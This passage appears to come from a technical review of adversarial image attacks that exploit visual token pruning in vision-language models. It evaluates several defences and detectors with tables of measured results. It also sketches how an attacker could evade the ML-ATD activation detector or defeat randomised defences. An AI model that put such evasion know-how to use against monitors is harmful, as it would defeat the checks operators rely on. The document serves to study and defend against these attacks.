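TCS reduced the failure rate under the adaptive attack by only a quarter on average, and at 192 tokens it didn't help at all. An attacker who prepares for TCS also loses little effectiveness if the defence is absent, since the undefended model's failure rate was 17.0% under the adaptive attack and 18.2% under ordinary CIRA. The unpruned model failed on about 7% of the questions under either attack, so the adaptive attack is no easier to notice in a full-token test.

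TCS raised the pruned model's accuracy under the adaptive attack from 58.4% to 61.3%, recovering about 30% of the accuracy lost to the attack.

Ordinary CIRA leaves fewer of the clean top K tokens in place than random selection would. With TCS, the adaptive attack left between 6.5% and 34.7% of them, about as many as random selection would. TCS apparently forced the attacker to scramble the ranking instead of inverting it, which may explain the remaining benefit, since scrambled rankings do less damage.

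Even 12.7% may not be the worst case, because the attack optimises each view separately, never uses the averaged ranking that TCS applies, and keeps the original 100 steps for a harder problem. Random shifts would prevent the attacker from knowing the exact views, much as MOAT's random resizing does, but an attacker can average over many possible shifts.

### Masking suspect regions

CAA alters only the patches that rank lowest in the clean image, so a defender might try to find and mask those patches before the image reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA. They masked either the regions that LLaVA ranks highest, where the altered patches should now be, or the lowest-ranked regions, where those patches came from. They used both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, which the attack had not targeted, to find the lowest-ranked regions.

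| Regions masked | Clean, all tokens | Clean, pruned | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, pruned | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 84.1% | 95.4% | 33.7% | 57.6% |
| Highest-ranked by LLaVA | 85.0% | 65.5% | 93.5% | 66.9% | 16.2% |
| Lowest-ranked by LLaVA | 95.4% | 83.6% | 91.2% | 34.2% | 52.6% |
| Lowest-ranked by Qwen2.5-VL | 93.6% | 80.6% | 92.3% | 39.8% | 47.1% |
| Random | 94.2% | 81.9% | 92.7% | 40.4% | 46.9% |

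Masking the highest-ranked regions doubled the pruned model's accuracy on attacked images but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by 18.5 points. The mask mostly covers the attacker's patches in attacked images, but in clean images it covers evidence the model needs.

The sensitivity gap of 16.2% slightly understates how well the mask works as a defence, because Zhang and colleagues compare the masked model's accuracy under attack with the clean accuracy of the model without a mask. The masked and pruned model was no less accurate under attack (66.9%) than on clean inputs (65.5%), so the whole problem is its poor clean accuracy.

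Masking the lowest-ranked regions fails for a different reason. The attack raises the rank of the attacker's patches, so LLaVA no longer ranks them lowest. Qwen2.5-VL's ranking should be less affected, but the two models differ in which regions they rank lowest, and a mask based on Qwen2.5-VL's ranking did no better than a random one.

Zhang and colleagues call these "adaptive defenses" because the defender knows how CAA works. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the mask. Such an attacker might not need to change the ranking, since masking the top regions of a clean image already removes what the pruned model needs. An operator could limit the harm to clean images by masking only suspicious ones, but that requires a way to detect them.

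### Detecting altered images

Zhang and colleagues report that detection also fails. They measured the similarity between the CLIP vectors of each image and a rotated, compressed or blurred copy. Adversarial images often change more than clean ones when transformed, but the similarities for clean and CAA images overlapped heavily. They also looked for shifts in the model's predictions. The area under the detection curve (AUROC) was about 0.5, meaning that detection was no better than chance at ranking a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one.

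The result on predictions follows almost directly from the design of CAA. The attack leaves the unpruned model's answers unchanged, so a detector that monitors those answers has little to detect.

Yan and colleagues got better results by looking inside the model. They compared three detectors:

- Feature Squeezing transforms the image and measures how much the answer's score against the correct answer changes. A deployed detector wouldn't have the correct answer, so this version has an unfair advantage.
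- Mahalanobis-Max measures how far the image's CLIP features lie from those of normal images. It learns what is normal from clean images and needs no examples of attacks.
- ML-ATD (Multi-Level Activation Trajectory Detector) looks for a known attack's characteristic effect on the model's internal activations.

ML-ATD reads activations at ten points: four layers of the image encoder, the input and output of the projector (the component that passes image tokens to the language model), and four layers of the language model. At each point it averages the image tokens into one vector f and scales it to length one. It learns a direction d, which runs from the average vector of harmless images to the average vector of attacked ones. The harmless images include copies with random noise, so the detector can't simply learn to recognise noise. For a new image, the score at that point is

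z = ((f − μ) · d − m) / s

where μ is the average vector of the harmless images, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation that their own projections have. ML-ATD then combines the scores across the layers of each of the three components into one number per component.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, followed by the share of attacked images it catches when it wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. "Attention loss only" is the version of FATA that doesn't protect the tokens' content.

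| Attack | Feature Squeezing | Mahalanobis-Max | ML-ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention loss only | 0.665 / 6.4% | 0.813 / 27.8% | 0.952 / 80.1% |
| FATA | 0.560 / 2.4% | 0.695 / 13.4% | 0.828 / 49.7% |
| CAA | 0.564 / 2.7% | 0.833 / 46.8% | 0.802 / 53.3% |
| CAGE | 0.797 / 14.7% | 0.936 / 64.7% | 0.913 / 69.4% |

Feature Squeezing caught 2.7% of the CAA images, fewer than flagging 5% of all images at random would, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result. The other two detectors caught about half of them, although the pixel changes were far smaller than in CAA's main tests. CAA is therefore hard to detect from the unpruned model's answers, but it leaves traces in the activations.

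ML-ATD learned its direction only from the attention-loss attack, so the other three attacks test whether it generalises. FATA is a weak test because it uses the same attention loss. CAA and CAGE are better tests, and ML-ATD had a lower AUROC on both than Mahalanobis-Max, which was not trained on any attacks. At the 5% setting, ML-ATD detected only about 5 to 7 points more. Training on one attack seems to help mainly against that attack and similar ones.

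The published rates are also hard to apply to a deployed detector. Yan and colleagues used the test images to set the threshold for 5% false alarms, but an operator would have to set it beforehand. The ML-ATD figures are averages over three separate detectors, one per component, and don't describe a combined system. Attacks may also be rare. If 100 of 100,000 images were FATA images, ML-ATD would catch about 50 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

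None of the four attacks in the comparison tries to evade ML-ATD. The projection onto d is a smooth function of the pixels, so an attacker who knew d could add a penalty on the projection to the attack's loss, at least for the layers of a public encoder. Adding FATA's semantic loss to the attention loss lowered ML-ATD's detection rate from 80.1% to 49.7%, even though Yan and colleagues designed the semantic loss to protect the unpruned model's answers, not to evade a detector.

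### Defending the encoder

Stabilising token selection does little against an attack that corrupts the tokens' content. With VisionZip, TCS lowered CAGE's average CSFR only from 5.7% to 3.9%. It also leaves full-token inference unchanged, so it can't prevent the errors that CAGE causes in the unpruned model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who designed CAGE, investigated two defences against it and describe the results as "somewhat encouraging" but not yet sufficient.

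A more direct approach is to retrain the encoder on attacked images, so that it produces nearly the same vectors for an altered image as for the original. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite as an existing defence, fine-tunes the encoder in this way. Li and colleagues tested CIRA on LLaVA's standard CLIP encoder, so their results don't show how a retrained encoder would rank its tokens.

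Training for stable vectors should help against CAGE and VEAttack, which distort them. It may do less to protect the ranking, because a token can lose its place while keeping most of its content, as CIRA showed. Scores near the cut-off are also so close that a small remaining change in attention could still alter which tokens are kept.

The saliency experiments by Levine and colleagues suggest the same, since training a classifier to resist attacks barely stabilised its saliency rankings. Saliency maps differ from attention scores, so this result is only a reason for doubt.

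A training loss that also penalises changes in attention would address the ranking directly. To test either kind of encoder, researchers would have to compute CIRA on the retrained encoder itself, since images computed on the standard encoder might fail simply because they don't transfer. They would also have to measure both the CSFR and the share of top tokens that survive.

### Testing with and without pruning

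Li and colleagues recommend paired testing, in which the model receives the same image and question twice, once with all its tokens and once with pruning. This shows whether an error comes from the pruning or from the model itself, but it doesn't stop any attack.

A complete test runs each question four times, using the clean and attacked images, each with and without pruning. Average accuracy is not enough because it doesn't show which answers changed. Yan and colleagues followed 14,316 cases that LLaVA answered correctly on the clean image with all its tokens. Under the FATA attack, 5.3% failed without pruning and another 23.3% failed only with it. But some of that 23.3% would have failed with pruning even on the clean image, since the pruning budgets in this test allowed pruning alone to reduce the model's accuracy by up to a fifth. Without a pruned run on the clean image, a tester would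 wrongly attribute those errors to the attack.

Testing only the smallest budget isn't enough either. On InternVL3.5, Yan and colleagues measured how much accuracy their adapted version of FATA removed at each retention rate:

| Share of tokens kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.5% | 5.2 points |
| 1/3 | 86.0% | 10.4 points |
| 2/9 | 80.8% | 12.3 points |
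| 1/9 | 70.8% | 14.6 points |
| 1/18 | 60.1% | 12.3 points |
| 1/36 | 50.0% | 8.1 points |

The loss peaked at a budget of a ninth of the tokens and shrank under heavier pruning, probably because the more heavily pruned model gave fewer correct answers even without the attack. The attack also gave extra weight to particular budgets, so another attack might peak elsewhere. An operator whose system prunes harder under load would need to test every budget the system can reach, with its actual compressor.

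A low rate of compression-specific failures in a paired test is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacks were built for pruning. VEAttack alone would have exposed far fewer of these failures in LLaVA than CIRA did. The test also needs questions with known answers. Li and colleagues point out that a correct answer isn't necessarily safe, so testing the jailbreaks that OOD-VTP and Safety-Aware Pruning target would require a different measure. They tested only single images, and in a video or a long conversation the evidence may be spread over many frames or turns.

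Running both the pruned and unpruned versions on live requests would turn the test into a detector, but it would take more compute than not pruning at all. It would also raise many false alarms, because pruning changes some answers on ordinary images too.

An operator who finds a high failure rate can keep more tokens, but this reduces the savings and may not be enough, since CIRA and CAA both still caused failures at large token budgets. Changing how pruning works might help more. Li and colleagues mention recoverable routing, in which a token left out at one stage can return at a later one. FastV deletes demoted tokens. A model that set them aside instead might be able to recover the important ones in later layers, though an attacker could respond by targeting the later selections too.
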